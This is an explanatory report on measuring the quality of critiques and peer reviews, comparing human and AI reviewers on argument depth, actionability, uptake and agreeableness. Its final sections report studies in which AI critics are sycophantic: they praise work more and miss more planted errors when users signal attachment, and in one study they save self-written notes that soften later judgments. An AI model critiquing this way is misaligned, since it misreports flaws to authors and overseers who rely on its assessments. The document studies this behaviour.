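To describe support in more detail, researchers use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into six parts. E contains only some of these parts.

| Part | What it does | In critique E |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The third sentence leaves out patients who should count |
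| Data | Gives the facts behind the claim | Forty patients dropped out |
| Warrant | Connects the facts to the claim | If none of the 40 improved, the drug's rate is 45%, below placebo |
| Backing | Gives general grounds for trusting the warrant | Absent; E could have said that random assignment keeps groups comparable only if everyone assigned is counted |
| Qualifier | Shows how sure the critic is | Arguably the word "if", since E doesn't claim that the drug fails |
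| Rebuttal | Says when the claim would not hold, or answers an objection | Absent; E could have said that the drug would still come out ahead if more than 15 of the 40 improved |

Yang and colleagues used these parts to score each weakness a review raises. A weakness scores 5 if it contains a rebuttal, 4 if its highest part is backing, 3 for a warrant, 2 for data and 1 for a bare claim. Qualifiers don't count, because they express uncertainty and don't develop the argument. A review's argument depth is the average score of its weaknesses.

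E scores 3. Adding the remark about 15 of the 40 would raise the score to 5 and improve the comment, because the authors would learn what evidence would save their conclusion. But argument depth measures how fully a critic argues, whatever the subject, so the following comment on the same report also scores 5, with a claim, a warrant and a rebuttal: "Write 'participants' instead of 'patients', because these people were taking part in research, unless the journal prefers otherwise."

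People also leave out warrants they expect readers to supply, and a statistician could supply the one missing from D. Low argument depth can therefore mean either that the critic had no reasons or that the reader didn't need them spelled out.

### The PRISM depth score

In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to score depth without asking an AI judge for an overall impression. They compared human reviewers with five AI reviewing systems on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. A language model split each review's summary, strengths and weaknesses into small units and labeled each unit as a claim or a premise (evidence for a claim). It then gave each premise a grounding level: 0 if it was vague, 1 if it referred to the paper under review, and 2 if it referred to the wider literature. The depth score was calculated from these labels and levels.

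Let *R* be the share of units that are premises, and *S* the average grounding level of the premises divided by 2, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The depth score is the harmonic mean of the two:

depth = 2*RS* / (*R* + *S*)

Suppose a review has ten units, four of them premises with grounding levels of 1, 1, 2 and 0. Then *R* is 4/10, or 0.4. The grounding levels average 1, so *S* is 0.5. The depth score is the harmonic mean of *R* and *S*, which is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.44. An ordinary average would be almost the same, at 0.45, but the two differ more when *R* and *S* are far apart. If all four premises were vague, *S* would be 0, and the harmonic mean would be 0 while the ordinary average would still be 0.2. Phan and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a review can't make up for vague evidence by supplying a lot of it.

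The formula has some odd consequences. A review can reach the maximum of 1 only if every unit is a premise and it makes no claims. A premise that cites another paper counts twice as much as one that refers to the paper under review, so E, which relies entirely on the report's own figures, could never get *S* above 0.5. Yet a contradiction between a paper's own figures can be the strongest evidence a critic has. Well-grounded praise also counts as much as well-grounded criticism, because the score covers the strengths section too.

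| Reviewer | Share of premises (*R*) | Grounding (*S*) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.557 | 0.481 | 0.493 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.614 | 0.437 | 0.483 |
| DeepReview | 0.588 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| SEA | 0.393 | 0.464 | 0.397 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.376 | 0.432 | 0.363 |
| TreeReview | 0.302 | 0.445 | 0.339 |

The table gives averages over reviews, so applying the formula to the other two columns doesn't exactly reproduce the depth column. Human reviewers scored highest on depth. CycleReviewer and DeepReview nearly matched them by offering more evidence, though it was slightly less well grounded. Grounding hardly varies between reviewers, and nearly all the difference in depth comes from the share of premises.

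Phan and colleagues also recorded what the units were about, which comes closer to measuring the level of a critique. About 26% of TreeReview's critique was about clarity and formatting, while the other four systems were close to human reviewers, at roughly 7% to 14%. These topic labels aren't part of the depth score.

Reviewers with higher depth scores did not find more of the critical flaws. Phan and colleagues pooled the flaws that human and AI reviewers had reported, had a model discard the invalid ones, and labeled the rest critical or minor. Reviewer2, which has the second-lowest depth score, found 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. Part of that lead comes from the method, because the pool includes each reviewer's own valid points, so a reviewer that makes many points contributes more of the list it is scored against. Still, Reviewer2 seems to have identified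 many flaws without giving arguments for them.

A critic can also look well supported by mostly making claims that are easy to support. In a separate measure, the benchmark checks reviewers' statements about novelty against earlier papers. SEA scored highest, at 0.854 compared with 0.802 for people. But 83% of its statements called the work new, compared with 62% of the human ones. Such statements pass fairly easily because the search only has to find nothing similar, while a reviewer who says an idea is old needs the paper that anticipated it.

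### Putting the worst problem first

The benchmark also has a score for prioritization, which rewards critics for mentioning critical flaws before minor ones. Each valid flaw contributes *w* / log₂(*p* + 1), where *w* is 2 for a critical flaw and 1 for a minor one, and *p* is the flaw's position in the review. A flaw therefore counts for less the later it comes. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum for the best possible order.

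The human reviewers averaged 0.975, and the five AI systems were between 0.967 and 0.984. Phan and colleagues conclude that putting serious problems first is close to universal. They may be right, but the formula makes low scores almost impossible. A review with one critical flaw and nine minor ones totals 5.54 if the critical flaw comes first and 4.83 if it comes last, so the worst order still scores 4.83/5.54, or 0.87. Shuffling the ten flaws at random would give about 0.90 on average. With five critical and five minor flaws, the worst order scores 0.82. Scores for reviews of this length therefore range from around 0.8 to 1, and 0.97 is good but not remarkable.

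A larger problem is that the score measures only whether critics put the points they made in a sensible order, which is a small part of knowing what matters most. A review that points out only two typos scores a perfect 1, because no critical flaw comes after them, even if the paper's main proof is wrong. With only two grades of severity, the score also can't distinguish a rather small sample from a comparison that leaves out 40 patients if both count as critical.

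Phan and colleagues also compared the scores of reviews of accepted papers with those of reviews of rejected papers. Human reviews differed significantly on four measures, including the share of critical flaws found, which was higher for rejected papers. For the AI systems, the only significant difference was in DeepReview's prioritization. Phan and colleagues take this as the strongest evidence that AI reviewers lack human judgment, because the systems seemed to apply the same standard to every paper. But conferences base their decisions partly on the human reviews, so those reviews would differ between accepted and rejected papers even if the reviewers' judgment were poor. The AI reviews had no influence on the decisions. A fairer test would use an outcome that neither kind of review had affected.

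### Human and AI reviews of 11,560 papers

Yang and colleagues' study is the largest comparison of level and support. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to write one review for each of the 11,560 ICLR papers. The ordinary prompt followed the conference's instructions to reviewers. Gemma also labeled every weakness and question. The researchers averaged the labels for each paper so that they could compare human and AI reviews of the same work.

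The levels of critique are adapted from a classification of knowledge in education research. Factual and procedural weaknesses are local and concern things like missing information, methods and experiments. Conceptual weaknesses concern the theory, assumptions, contribution or interpretation. "Metacognitive" weaknesses concern whether the authors understand the limits of their work and its place in the field. Critique of the last two kinds of weakness counts as high-order.

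On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses in human reviews were high-order, compared with 37.9% in Gemma's. Gemma scored higher on argument depth, averaging 1.75 to people's 1.58 on a scale that goes up to 5. Most of its lead came from warrants, which it included more often by 12 percentage points. It was hardly more likely than people to supply backing or rebuttals. Both averages are below 2, so the typical weakness from either was little more than a claim, perhaps with a fact to support it.

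The questions showed a similar split. Gemma asked more questions about causes, mechanisms and assumptions (by 5.6 percentage points) and more that required authors to connect several parts of the paper (by 13.5 points). Human reviewers asked more questions pointing to a concrete revision (by 5.9 points). All these differences were in the same direction for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers, so they don't seem to depend on the paper's quality.

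These are shares, but by count Gemma's reviews contained more high-order weaknesses. They averaged about 13 weaknesses in total, compared with about seven in a single human review, which implies around five high-order weaknesses in a Gemma review and around three in a human one. An author who wants as many high-order criticisms as possible might therefore prefer Gemma's review, but an overseer would have to pick them out from about twice as many points.

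Whether a criticism is high-order also doesn't determine how important it is. Critique E is about the trial's analysis, so it would probably count as procedural, even though it undoes the trial's conclusion. "The report doesn't discuss what the drug means for the field" would count as high-order, but it would fit most short trial reports. Yang and colleagues interpret the human lead as a sign that reviewers were setting priorities, but they measured the subject of each criticism. Without a ranking of each paper's actual problems, the study can't show whether the human reviewers chose the most important ones.

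### Asking for an expert review

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt would close the gap. They had Gemma review 600 of the papers again, 200 each from the accepted, rejected and withdrawn groups. The new prompt kept the review format but put the emphasis on the research's importance, its theoretical contribution, whether the claims matched the methods and evidence, alternative explanations, robustness and significance for the field. The table shows averages for the 600 papers.

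| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Argument depth (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses both high-order and reasoned | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Questions pointing to a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The prompt included an instruction to attend to contribution and significance, but the share of high-order weaknesses rose by only three percentage points, less than half the gap to the human level. Argument depth, already above the human level, rose by 1.2 points on a scale with a range of four. Questions that pointed to a revision became even rarer.

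The third row shows the share of weaknesses that Yang and colleagues call "expert-like". The expert-style prompt more than tripled this share in Gemma's reviews, to over four times the human share. The high-order share barely moved, so Gemma was criticizing much the same kinds of things as before but giving reasons far more often. Dividing the third row by the first suggests that roughly 20% of high-order weaknesses came with reasons in human reviews, compared with 31% in Gemma's reviews with the ordinary prompt and 93% with the expert-style prompt.

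Gemma changed mostly in how it presented its points, though someone who read the new reviews, or scored them for expert-like weaknesses, would conclude that it had become a far better critic. Stated reasons are still useful, because an overseer can check them. But the labels record only whether a reason is present, so a false or irrelevant reason scores as well as a good one. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the reasons were sound, so their study can't rule out that the criticisms improved. It does show that argument depth can rise a long way with little change in level, so argument depth is a poor measure of depth on its own.

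Human beginners have responded differently to being told what experts look for. Wallace and Hayes (1991), in *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, asked two groups of first-year students to revise the same text. One group first had eight minutes of instruction on how to revise the text as a whole, and the other was only told to make it better. The instructed students made significantly more large-scale changes, and judges rated their versions significantly better. The students already had some ability to revise this way but had not understood that the task called for it. Gemma's instructions were also brief, but no one judged whether its reviews had improved, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

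### What the models and labels limit

Gemma 3 27B is a small model, far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so its modest response to the expert-style prompt may not carry over to them. Zubeldia and colleagues found that longer instructions made several stronger models much better at detecting planted errors. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the writer, the labeler or both, and most of the main differences under the ordinary prompt kept their direction. This shows that the pattern isn't peculiar to Gemma, but Qwen3-32B is of similar size, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

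In the main analysis, Gemma labeled both its own reviews and the human ones. A model may detect a warrant more readily when it is phrased as the model would phrase it. Gemma's labels for whether a weakness was reasoned, which largely determine argument depth, also matched human labels less well than most of its other labels did. The jump from 1.77 to 2.96 is too large to dismiss as noise, but part of it could come from Gemma detecting its own signposting, such as "this matters because".

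Some of the human reviewers had revised their text after receiving Thakkar and colleagues' AI feedback, and others may have used AI tools of their own. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that 17% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences involved some help from a language model. If so, the human reviews are more like Gemma's than unaided reviews would have been, and the true differences may be somewhat larger than those measured.

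## When a critique can be acted on

A criticism can be deep and well supported and still leave the author unsure what to change. Actionability is how clearly a criticism specifies what to change and how. The QuAL score gives one point for any suggestion, from "add more evidence" to the exact sentence to insert.

### Stated or implied, concrete or vague

For their RevUtil dataset, Sadallah and colleagues defined actionability by two questions. Does the comment state an action, or does the author have to infer one? Once the author knows the action, is it clear how to carry it out? The answers give five levels:

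| Score | Action | How to do it | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | The paper's main idea is not new. |
| 2 | Implied | Vague | It isn't clear whether the trend holds for other kinds of model. |
| 3 | Stated | Vague | You should address the lack of technical novelty. |
| 4 | Implied | Concrete | Other researchers compare their results with methods X and Y. |
| 5 | Stated | Concrete | What happens if you use metric X instead of Y? |

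A concrete hint scores higher than a vague instruction. Sadallah and colleagues reason that authors can often infer an action that a reviewer only implied, but they can't carry it out until they know what it involves. A question can earn full marks if the author has to do something definite to answer it.

Raters agreed on actionability more than on any other quality in the dataset (average weighted kappa 0.614), but they still differed over how much detail an author needs. When a reviewer complained that a paper did not clearly explain the architecture used in its experiments, two raters scored the comment high and the third scored it low. GPT-4o was stricter than people, giving the lower score in nine of ten large disagreements that Sadallah and colleagues examined, and it tended to rate reviewers' questions as too vague to act on.

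The five critiques of the drug trial might score as follows:

| Critique | Action | Score | Result if the authors follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear report, add detail on methods | Stated, vague | 3 | A longer report with the same flaw |
| B: small sample, run a larger trial | Stated, concrete | 5 | A larger trial, perhaps with the same flaw |
| C: 45 of 60 is 70%, correct it (false) | Stated, concrete | 5 | A new error |
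| D: counts only the 60 who finished | Implied | 1 to 4 | A sound comparison, if they infer the action |
| E: leaves out the 40 dropouts, report all 100 | Stated, concrete | 5 | A sound comparison |

Three of the five get full marks, though a rater who wanted B to name a number of patients might give it a 3. A rater who infers from D that the authors should count all 100 patients would give it a 4, and one who doesn't would give it a 1.

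### Clear advice that is wrong

Clear instructions can make a false criticism more harmful. If C had said only that the percentages looked odd, the authors would have redone the division and found nothing wrong. Because C supplies a replacement figure, a hurried author can paste it in. B's advice is also clear, but it doesn't deal with the dropouts. An actionability score therefore means little until someone has checked that the criticism is correct and that the proposed action would fix the problem.

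Suppose a critic makes ten points, of which eight are actionable, four are correct, and three are both. The actionability rate is 80% overall and 75% among the correct points. Both rates are high, yet more of the actionable points are wrong (five) than correct (three). The five wrong ones are the most likely to damage the work because the author can act on them, so a fair report of the critic's performance would include both counts.

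*Setting The Table with Intent* (Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared critiques written with and without access to a reference answer. GPT-4o chose columns for a table comparing research papers, wrote a critique saying what was wrong with the columns and how to edit them, and then made the edit. When GPT-4o could see the columns that the table's real authors had used, its critiques raised the score for matching them from 0.267 to 0.307. Without seeing those columns, it scored 0.263 after editing, no better than before. Adding example critiques to the prompt lowered the score to 0.253, a significant drop.

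The researchers read 25 unaided critiques and found that 24% were too generic, 20% contained small factual errors and 20% contained mistakes in reasoning. The comparison favors the informed critiques, since they could pass on part of the answer, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, only the informed critiques improved the table, even though both kinds proposed an edit.

Learning Commons' *Actionability* (2026) documents an AI judge for feedback on writing by students in grades 8 and 9. The judge reads both the student's text and the feedback, and checks for a clear target and a next step that the student could take without further explanation. Feedback without a next step also passes if the text needed no revision. A judge that always required a next step would encourage critics to invent changes when none are needed. However, the listed criteria don't include whether the advice is correct,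 and the judge's 95% agreement with experts was measured on only 19 examples.

### From comment to revision

A rating of actionability is a prediction that the author will be able to use the comment. Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, looked at what authors did. They took 24 history essays by undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, each reviewed anonymously online by about six classmates, and split the reviews into 1,073 comments. Coders first sorted these into praise, summaries of the essay and criticism. For each criticism, they recorded:

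- whether it named a problem, offered a solution or did both
- whether the author could easily find the place it referred to
- whether it explained the problem or the solution
- whether it concerned the whole essay or a single passage
- whether the reviewer softened it, for instance with a compliment or a question

The coders then compared the first and second drafts to see which criticisms the authors had acted on. They also looked for misunderstanding or disagreement in the authors' remarks on the reviews. False criticisms were less of a concern than they would be with an AI critic, since two experts agreed with over 92% of the comments they rated.

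Authors acted on about 54% of the criticisms. Of the ten features tested, only solutions had a significant direct link with revision. Authors acted on 58% of the criticisms that offered a solution and 48% of those that didn't. Understanding made a larger difference, as authors acted on 69% of the problems they understood and 46% of those they misunderstood. Four features were linked to understanding:

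| Feature | Understood with it | Understood without it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the problem or solution | 83% | 59% | +24 |
| Summary of the essay | 100% | 84% | +16 |
| Solution | 82% | 68% | +14 (just short of significant) |
| Explanation of the problem | 62% | 79% | −17 |

Nelson and Schunn suggest why it might help for a reviewer to say where a problem occurs and to summarize the essay. An author who reads that the transitions are weak may check the first few, find nothing wrong and give up, even though the weak ones come later. A summary shows the author how the reviewer understood the essay, so the author can see when a criticism comes from a misreading.

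In Nelson and Schunn's model, these features help authors understand a problem, and understanding leads to revision. Even if both links are causal, the combined effect is small. Location raises understanding by 24 percentage points and understanding raises revision by 23, so location should raise revision by 0.24 × 0.23, or about 5.5 points. The observed difference was 1 point, and the sample was too small to distinguish between 5.5 points and no effect. For solutions, the same calculation predicts about 3 points, while the observed difference was 10. Some of the remaining 7 points may come from authors who applied a fix without understanding the problem, which Nelson and Schunn warn can lead to an unsuccessful revision.

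The evidence for the model is thin. Many students wrote no remarks on the reviews they received, so the results on understanding are based on at most 150 criticisms. Coders also assumed that an author had understood a problem unless the author's remarks showed otherwise. The study is correlational, so explanations may look harmful only because reviewers explained the problems that were hardest to grasp. Nelson and Schunn suspect instead that novice reviewers explain badly, and they cite a study in which an instructor's explanations improved students' writing.

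Wu and Schunn tested a similar model on 185 American high-school students in *From feedback to revisions* (2020). They separated general suggestions, such as adding more evidence, from solutions that say which evidence to add. Solutions again predicted understanding, but agreement with the feedback now also predicted revision. Students were more likely to agree with a criticism when it came with praise.

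### Uptake as a measure

Uptake is what authors do in response to a critique. Nelson and Schunn measured it from edits, but authors' replies also record it. At many computer-science conferences, authors answer their reviewers in a public rebuttal, where they report changes, promise them or argue against them. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 75,542 critique points from ICLR 2024 reviews with the authors' reply to each. GPT-5 then sorted the replies into five categories, and its labels matched human ones in 89% of the cases checked.

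| Authors' reply | All points | Points about presentation | Points about theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has made a specific revision | 44.3% | 60.6% | 33.2% |
| Gives a specific plan to revise | 10.0% | 16.8% | 8.7% |
| Makes a vague promise | 2.7% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| Defends the paper without changing it | 41.1% | 16.4% | 53.5% |
| Deflects or reframes the point | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Wu and colleagues used this record to train a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write more actionable critiques. They first trained it on ordinary review comments, then on pairs of comments about the same paper and topic, so that it would prefer whichever had led to more revision. Human raters gave the resulting model 3.46 out of 5 for actionability, compared with 3.28 before the training on pairs. GPT-5-chat scored 3.38, which was not significantly different from the trained model's score, but it scored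 significantly higher on overall helpfulness, at 4.47 compared with 4.26.

The main weakness of uptake as a measure is that authors readily accept easy suggestions. They revised for 60.6% of points about presentation and 33.2% of points about theory, as one would expect when redrawing a figure may take an afternoon and a gap in a proof may have no repair. Wu and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing only points on the same topic. They also note that about half of the points on more substantial topics, such as theory and experiments, led to a revision or a specific plan. But points on the same topic can still differ in difficulty. Authors will add a row to a table of experimental results more readily than they will act on an objection that the experiment can't test the paper's claim.

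Authors also have reasons to accept points they don't believe. They want the reviewer to raise the paper's score, and making a promise takes little effort. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some promises are strategic and that rebuttals show only what authors did or said during the review period. Flattering suggestions, such as emphasizing how original the method is, are also easy to accept. In the drug-trial example, the authors could satisfy A with a sentence about dosing, but following E might force them to give up their conclusion. That gives them a motive to defend the original count, so A could score higher than E on uptake.

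Both studies also left out some of the comments that were hardest to use. Wu and colleagues removed points that received no plausible reply, although authors may stay silent because they couldn't act on a comment. Nelson and Schunn excluded 18 comments that were too vague for coders to tell whether the author had acted on them.

### Damaging critiques one way at a time

Researchers can measure what a fix contributes to a critique by removing it and keeping the rest. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with critiques of AI-written video captions in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. In their system, a model drafts a detailed caption, a trained expert writes what is wrong and how to correct it, and the model revises the caption. The researchers used the drafts, critiques and corrected captions to train an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write, judge and critique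 captions.

They then had language models damage the experts' critiques in one of three ways, and compared the results of training on each version:

- **Inaccurate:** a false detail replaces a correct one, or the critique gains a false point. "The man is wearing black, not white" becomes "the man is wearing blue, not white".
- **Incomplete:** the critique loses a necessary correction.
- **Without the fix:** the complaint stays but the answer goes, leaving "the man is not wearing white".

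The scores below for writing captions and critiques measure how closely the model's wording matched the experts' final versions. The score for judging is how often the model rated a corrected caption above the draft. Guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Writing captions | Judging captions | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Without the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
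| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |

Removing the fix from the critiques lowered the model's scores by 4.8 points on writing captions and 22.6 on judging them. Missing corrections lowered the scores by 5.7 and 33.2 points, and inaccuracy lowered them by 6.1 and 42.7. With inaccurate critiques, the model recognized the corrected caption slightly less often than chance. The same model trained on captions alone scored 12.0 for writing them, so the inaccurate critiques barely improved its writing score.

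Accuracy mattered most and the fix least on all three tasks, even though the models that damaged the critiques were told to remove every fix in one version and to change, add or delete only one detail per critique in the other two. The three kinds of damage also overlap. If a critique had only one correction to delete, or consisted entirely of guidance, the models were told to replace it with a statement that the caption needed no edits. That statement is false, so inaccuracy probably accounts for part of the loss in the versions that removed a correction or the fixes.

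The experiment shows how useful critiques are for training a model, which may differ from how useful they are to a human author. Correcting a caption also usually takes only a few words, which anyone can check by watching the video, whereas correcting a flawed trial may require running a new one.

### Fixes, learning and oversight

One objection to ready-made fixes is that an author can apply them without thinking. Nelson and Schunn describe a study of tenth-graders in which direct corrections had no effect between the first and second drafts and hurt the writing between the second and third. Advice about what was missing did help between the first two drafts. Nelson and Schunn also distinguish performance, which is improvement from one draft to the next, from learning, which carries over to a new assignment, and their own results concern only performance. Wu and Schunn (2021) point out that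 most studies of peer review have this limitation, and that there are theoretical reasons to doubt that whatever improves a document also improves the author's later writing.

Much of the learning may come from finding the problem. Yang and Schunn (2026) note that peer feedback is an important learning opportunity, especially for the students who provide it, though the benefits vary widely between studies and courses. An author who gets every criticism from an AI system may therefore miss some practice at finding problems, whether or not the criticisms come with fixes. This concern is strongest for students, while a researcher with a paper to correct may reasonably want the fix.

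Giving the reason along with the fix partly answers the objection. Wu and Schunn (2020) cite an argument by Gielen and colleagues that explanations matter more than accuracy in making peer feedback improve performance. That seems too strong for AI critiques, which can include fluent explanations of false points, but an author who has the reason can at least check it.

Overseers need the reason more than the fix. Critique E contains both. With only the reason, it reads: "The third sentence leaves out the 40 who dropped out. If none of them improved, the drug's rate is 45%, below placebo." A journal editor could check the arithmetic and reject the conclusion. With only the fix, it reads: "Report all 100 and say why the 40 left." The authors could do this, but the editor couldn't tell whether leaving out the patients was a minor reporting problem or invalidated the conclusion.

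On the RevUtil scale, the version with only the fix would still score 5, while the version with only the reason could score at most 4. Sadallah and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not suit the review comments that are meant for the people deciding on a paper. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers ask too few questions that point to a revision, but this matters less to an editor than to an author.

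Cen and colleagues found that about half of the critiques in an OpenAI dataset on summaries and question answering, and 90% of those in a dataset on video questions, offered no usable fix. They treat this as a defect. One example is a critique saying that a summary of global reactions should include the African Union's response, without saying what the response was. A model rewriting the summary without the source couldn't add it, but an overseer with the source could look for the response and confirm the omission.

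## Agreeable critique

Agreeableness means making a critique less accurate so that it is closer to what its reader wants to hear. Researchers who study language models call this sycophancy. For example, a critic who knows that the drug-trial researchers hope to hear that the drug works may not mention the dropouts, or may decide that they don't matter.

A critic who tells authors that their sound trial is sound may please them, but the assessment is still accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that should be corrected. Agreeable critique can also be harsh, because an editor who has already decided to reject a paper may want to hear that it is bad.

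### Courtesy, deserved praise and leniency

Courtesy affects how a critic words a finding, so E could open with "Thank you for a clear report" without weakening its critique. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) scores warmth and sycophancy separately for this reason. Under its rules, a model can be as warm as the situation warrants, but it fails if it calls a draft good and hides the main objection in a list of small edits.

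Praise is a problem only when the work doesn't deserve it. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure excess praise as the praise in a reply minus the praise the situation warrants, with a minimum of zero. Their estimate of what is warranted depends on how good the work is and how good they would expect it to be from that person, so a five-year-old warrants more praise than an engineer for solving the same arithmetic problem. That suits teaching better than review, since an editor needs to know whether a trial supports its conclusion, regardless of who ran it. People also disagree about which praise is excessive. When two experienced schoolteachers labeled replies as excessive or not, their agreement (kappa) was 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers.

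A lenient critic is generous to everyone. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two older open-weight models review 165 ICLR submissions from their text, without figures. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 out of 10 for clear rejections and 6.8 for clear accepts, while both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. The models found only 12.1% of planted errors. Attaching a prestigious or an obscure university to the paper changed neither the scores nor the share of errors found. The models had no indication of what their reader hoped to hear, so the study shows leniency but leaves open whether they were also agreeable. By contrast, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found that revealing authors' identities lowered AI reviewers' rejection recommendations by about a quarter, mostly because of institutional prestige.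 This bias towards status differs from agreeableness because it can favor an author whom the reader has no wish to please.

AI feedback on students' work is often lenient in tone. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports praise in 47% to 57% of AI feedback on the weakest answers, compared with 22.6% of instructors' feedback. The tone of the AI feedback hardly varied with the grade. Vagueness differs from leniency, because a critic may be vague just because it has nothing to say. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the weakest AI reviewer often restated a solution's reasoning in polished language and declared it correct without checking it.

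### Specific but agreeable

Critique A calls the report clear and well organized and asks for more detail on methods. It is both generic and pleasant, and the two often go together because a vague comment is a safe way to avoid upsetting anyone. A request for more detail doesn't threaten the conclusion, whereas any precise comment about the third sentence probably would. But two more critiques of the same report show that they can come apart:

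- F: "The third sentence rightly counts only the 60 who finished, since dropouts can't show what the drug does. Add that it beat placebo by 15 points."
- G: "The methods are weak, the analysis is careless and the conclusion is premature."

F describes something true of this report and few others, then defends it. A rater using the QuAL scale could give F full marks, yet F is worse for the authors than A because it gives them a reason to keep the flaw. G is harsh, but it could apply to thousands of reports. Its verdict on the conclusion happens to be right, though nobody could tell that from reading G.

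F might be an honest mistake, since many people believe that dropouts don't count. A might come from a lazy critic who writes the same thing to everyone. To tell whether either is agreeable, we would need to know what the critic would have written for a reader who hoped the drug would fail.

### Changing only the cue

Researchers can run this comparison on an AI critic, because it will review the same work repeatedly without remembering the last time:

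1. Choose work with known faults, ideally planted errors, and keep a clean copy.
2. Ask for a critique in neutral words.
3. Ask again with one added cue, such as "I wrote this", "I really like this" or "I really dislike this".
4. Repeat each request several times. AI reviews vary so much, as Dycke and Gurevych found, that a single pair proves little.
5. Compare the tone, the score and the number of planted errors reported. On the clean copy, count the false flags.

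The number of errors a critic reports matters more than its tone or score. Suppose a critic reports seven of ten planted errors after a neutral request. Adding "I wrote this" to the request may make the critique warmer, which is only courtesy if it still reports all seven. But if it reports only four, the reader misses three errors without knowing it, even if the tone hasn't changed. An inflated score is worse than a warmer tone but less harmful than omitted errors. It can mislead a committee that reads only the score, but anyone who also has the list of errors can correct for it.

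A plain count still doesn't show when a critic mentions the 40 dropouts but calls them a minor point. Researchers should therefore also record whether the critic played down a serious error.

The neutral request is hard to choose because its wording can change the result. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. "Luna is the better choice, right?" drew 7 points less agreement than "Is Luna the better choice?" But "I should go with Luna, right?" drew 17 points less than "Should I go with Luna?", so the same models looked much more resistant with a different baseline. The result also depends on the cue. Many newer models resisted "right?", but telling a model "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. A developer who tested only "right?" could wrongly conclude that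 the problem had gone away.

### The original experiment

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, introduced a way to test whether an AI assistant's critique of a text depends on what the user says about it. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with a statement that the user liked, disliked, had written or had not written the text. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each new comment was more positive than the one given without the statement.

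Feedback positivity is the share of texts that received a more positive comment. If 85% of texts received a more positive comment when the user liked them and 20% did when the user disliked them, the 65-point difference would measure the assistant's sycophancy. All five assistants were more positive about texts the user liked or had written, and more negative about texts the user disliked.

This experiment measures only tone. An assistant that found every error in a solution but reported them more gently to the solution's author would still look sycophantic. In other experiments in the same paper, the assistants also changed their answers to factual questions. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. These models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the texts to count missed errors.

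### Tests of recent models

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's earlier request for kindness affects later critiques. In one conversation, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby where criticism hurt. The model could save a note about this for future conversations. In a new conversation, it judged work by the same user, with or without the note. The table shows results for some of the five Claude models tested.

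| Task | Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors in the user's mathematics | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 29.3% |
| | Opus 4.7 | 15.6% | 21.8% |
| Missed fallacies in the user's arguments | Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| | Fable 5 | 18.7% | 24.2% |
| Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 84.0% |

With the notes, four of the five models missed significantly more mathematical errors, and three missed significantly more fallacies. Only two models gave flawed olympiad proofs higher grades, and the increase was less than a fifth of a grade. About half of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, although the users had asked for kindness about something else. In those cases, the model was partly following an instruction it had written itself.

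The effect was much larger for poems, whose quality is a matter of judgment. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in excessive praise, which appeared in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to moral reasoning but 0.3% of its replies to chemistry answers. A test on mathematics may therefore understate how agreeable a critic is about an essay's style or a paper's importance.

Studies of essays and code found similar effects. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that AI feedback on identical essays contained more praise and less constructive criticism when the student was identified as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. This is closer to stereotyping than to agreeableness, because the feedback depended on how the student was described rather than on what the student wanted, but both reduce the criticism a student receives. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in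 Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) found that models often agreed with the user's stated assumption about whether a program had a code smell (a sign of poor design), although the code was the same. Telling the models to examine the evidence before giving a verdict reduced the problem.

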